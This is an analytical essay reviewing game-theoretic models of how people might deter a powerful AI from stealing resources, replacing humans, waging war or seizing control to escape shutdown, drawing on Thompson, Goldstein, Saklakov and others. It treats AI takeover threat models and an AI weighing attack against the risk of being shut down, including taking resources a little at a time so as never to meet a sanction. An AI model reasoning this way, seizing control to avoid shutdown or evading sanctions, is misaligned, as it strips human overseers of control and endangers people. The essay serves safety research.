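The punishment can be small because people also recover the zinc. If they could only fine the AI and it kept what it stole, the fine would have to exceed 6, the difference between the AI's payoffs from stealing and trading. Recovery also matters more than the fine when sanctions are uncertain. With no fine at all, the AI trades if it thinks people will recover the zinc more than 60 per cent of the time. Adding the fine lowers that threshold only to about 55 per cent.

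Thompson points out that people may rationally tolerate some theft, much as societies tolerate some crime. If they lose 2 from a theft but would lose 3 by imposing a sanction, they do better to tolerate the theft. The AI could therefore use salami tactics, taking a little zinc at a time and never meeting a sanction. To prevent this, people would need a sanction for small thefts that does them less harm, or a reputation worth protecting.

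### When sanctions are impossible

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, and looks for other reasons why it might not take everything.

One is competition. Several equally strong AIs each control their own area, and people can move some of their zinc production from one to another. If the local AI takes everything, it gets $S$ now but only $s$ in each later period, because people have left. If it merely skims, it gets $T$ in every period, where $S > T > s$. With a discount factor of $\delta$, skimming is at least as good as stealing when

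$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta(S-s) \geq S-T$$

If the three payoffs are 10, 7 and 3, the AI skims as long as its discount factor is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. People deter theft here by choosing to leave after it happens, and the threat is credible because they lose less by leaving than by staying to be robbed. The threat depends on people having somewhere to go, and would fail if the AIs colluded.

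The second case has a single AI and no escape. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what its people produce. If the ruler takes everything this year, they have little reason to produce next year, so the ruler does better by taxing them. The condition for taxing is the same inequality as before. But people no longer threaten anything, and in Thompson's words they are "at the whim of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The AI holds back only because it would lose future output. Thompson admits that the same interest is compatible with slavery, although a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that raised their output.

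In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc to live on, so there is hardly anything to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose a completed trade is worth 6 to it, ignoring people is worth 4, and it discounts a delivery by the factor $\beta$ because it has to wait. It pays if $6\beta \geq 4$, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.67. People deliver because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. However, Thompson's payoffs leave out the work of producing the zinc, and a heavy enough workload might tempt people to take the payment and stop.

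Withholding zinc works somewhat like denial, because it reduces what the AI can gain by theft. Otherwise, the AI holds back here because it would lose the profit from trade, as in the case of the single ruler. Only the threat to leave for a rival is deterrence by punishment.

### If people can be replaced

All three cases depend on human output being worth more to the AI than whatever could replace it. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at making zinc, it may gain more by leaving the zinc to them and spending its time designing spacecraft.

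That shows why an AI would trade with people who already exist and whose land it cannot use, but not that it would keep them alive. People need food, energy and space, and a factory on the same land might make more zinc than they do. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived because, although they could still pull carts, their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

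Thompson's condition changes if the AI, after taking everything, can install machines that yield 8 in every later period, instead of the 3 it would get from impoverished people. Taxing people yields only 7, so the AI replaces them however patient it is. Patience now strengthens its incentive to replace them, because a more patient AI gives more weight to the extra unit it would gain in each later period. If the machines yielded 6, the AI would tax people only if its discount factor were at least 0.75, compared with 0.43 in the original case.

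Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. It would have no reason to steal, but its factories might still poison people, and he suggests that those people could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since a self-sufficient AI by definition needs nothing they produce.

Even if AI systems need people in general, that may not be enough for people to deter them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that reproduce with human help, without assuming that any of them reasons about human welfare. People can favour a system by giving it resources or restoring it after a failure. Serving people uses up resources that a self-directed system would spend on copying itself, so helpfulness is a disadvantage unless people reward it. A line of AI systems could therefore depend on human resources and still gain nothing by being useful to humans.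 To influence such systems, people must be able to tell which ones are helpful and help only those.

### War between rough equals

Goldstein considers an earlier stage, when AI systems have conflicting goals but only about as much power as humanity. He deliberately excludes much stronger systems because models of strategic conflict would not apply to them, just as they do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less by fighting.

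If humans and AI were roughly equal in power, war would harm both sides enough that they would prefer a bargain, but Goldstein thinks they might well fail to reach one because they may disagree about who would win. They would have no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, biological weapons might be useless against machines, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. People who thought of AI systems as docile tools might put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent.

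A modest disagreement about who would win a war can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. The AI thinks it would win 60 per cent of the time, so it wants at least 0.5. People think it would win only 30 per cent of the time, so they will give it at most 0.4. No division satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate by more than the total cost of war, here 20 percentage points, so a lower cost means that a smaller disagreement can lead to war.

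Shifts in power are a bigger obstacle to a bargain when the bargain itself would cause them. If the AI accepts an off switch, people can use it to demand more later, and if people let the AI improve itself, it can use its new abilities to demand more from them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

A war might also be hard to limit. Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by settling on lines both can recognise, such as a coastline. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to match those it is supposed to spare. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should then hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Goldstein suggests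 giving AI systems territory of their own. This would create a visible border and give them something to lose.

Goldstein's argument does not cover a superintelligence, but his bargaining model shows what happens as an AI approaches that level. If the AI would win a war 99.9 per cent of the time and would lose 0.0001 of what is at stake by fighting, it should accept any share above 0.9989, which leaves people about a thousandth. That would be ample if Christiano is right, since he estimates that sparing people would take a billionth or less of the AI's resources. But people would also need the AI to keep to the deal the following year, when its chance of winning might be 99.9999 per cent.

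*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. If the AI expected them to try, both sides could have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

### The price of peace

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how large a cost would keep an AI from attacking. The AI earns 1 for every period in which it runs and multiplies the value of each later period by $\gamma$. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability $p$ in each period. It can instead seize control at a one-off cost of $C$, missing one period's reward, and then run for ever. The two options are worth

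$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \qquad \text{seize control: } \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C$$

Peace requires the first to be greater than the second, so the cost must exceed

$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $p$ is 1 per cent, $C^*$ is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. An AI that could expect 100 if nobody ever shut it down would give up nearly half of that to remove the risk, so a small cost is far too small to deter it. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, $C^*$ falls to about 3.7. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, the AI would not attack even if attacking had no cost.

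Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so cooperation cannot last. If it would lose something and people know this, both sides can cooperate. Saklakov doubts that anyone could reliably check what a complex system would lose. He thinks the most dependable remedy is to build an AI that dislikes seizing control, which in the model amounts to a very large $C$.

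Shutdown in this model falls on an AI that is cooperating, so it does not deter attack. Making it rarer lowers $C^*$, the cost needed to keep the AI from attacking. If people shut down a cooperating AI only 0.1 per cent of the time, $C^*$ drops from 48.75 to about 8. If they never do, $C^*$ is −1, and the AI has no reason to attack even when attacking costs nothing. Promising to spare a cooperating AI can therefore do more to prevent an attack than threatening a heavier punishment.

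Saklakov also assumes that an attack always works. If it instead works with probability $u$, and a failed attack ends in shutdown, then attacking is worth $99u - C$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown while cooperating | Cost of attacking | Chance of success above which the AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 51% |
| 1% | 5 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 97% |

A cost of 5 helps a little in each case, but a trustworthy promise and a real chance of defeat matter much more. If a superintelligence were sure to win, people would need the full $C^*$ to deter it.

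A patient AI is safer in Thompson's model, because its future income comes from people, but more dangerous in Saklakov's, because people threaten its future income. Thompson and Saklakov both expect a superintelligence to be patient, so whether patience makes it safer depends on whether it still needs people.

### Risk-averse AI and deals

The agents in these models are hypothetical. Current AI systems need not be maximisers, and an experiment on one does not show how patient or greedy a superintelligence would be. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that fears of a takeover concern future systems that optimise for some state of the world, while research on today's systems often relies on proxies for such optimisation. This uncertainty leaves some room for hope, since developers might be able to influence later systems' goals and attitudes to risk.

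One proposal is to make AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that a misaligned one would prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble on taking over. Suppose an AI with $x$ units of resources has a utility of $x/(x+1)$, which never reaches 1. People offer it 9 units to cooperate, which would give it a utility of 0.9. A takeover would bring it a million units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The AI should accept the offer unless its chance of success is above about 90 per cent. An AI that valued every unit equally would refuse if its chance exceeded 9 in a million.

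The prospect of losing a payment of 9 units can therefore deter the AI from attempting a takeover that would win it a million. But the loss must follow a failed attempt. Once the takeover has succeeded, destroying even half of the million units would lower the AI's utility by only about 0.000001, so people would do better to make failure more likely than to threaten to punish success. The payment must also grow as the AI gets stronger, from 9 units to nearly 1,000 if its chance of success reaches 99.9 per cent.

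An AI might also settle for little because its goal does not require much. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that gathering extreme amounts of power does not generally promote an agent's goals better than gathering moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt this in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), arguing that many goals are open-ended and that more power would usually help with those. If they are right, developers can't count on AIs having modest ambitions by default.

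Deals can also appeal to a risk-neutral AI, because a payment it would lose by attacking reduces the punishment needed to deter it. Redwood Research thinks impatient AIs would be more willing to make such deals and less interested in a takeover whose rewards came late. But an impatient AI that did take over would be less willing to delay its expansion to spare people.

Both sides would have to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein, whom Saklakov cites, argue that dealings among several humans and AI systems tend towards conflict unless the parties have strong ways of cooperating or building trust. People can make their promises more credible by paying in instalments while the AI cooperates. The AI's promises are harder to rely on if it is growing stronger. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and any attempt is certain to be punished. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of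 success and the punishment is slightly more than 5, a payment of 25 is enough to deter it. If its chance rises to 90 per cent the following year, the same punishment will deter it only with a payment of about 85.
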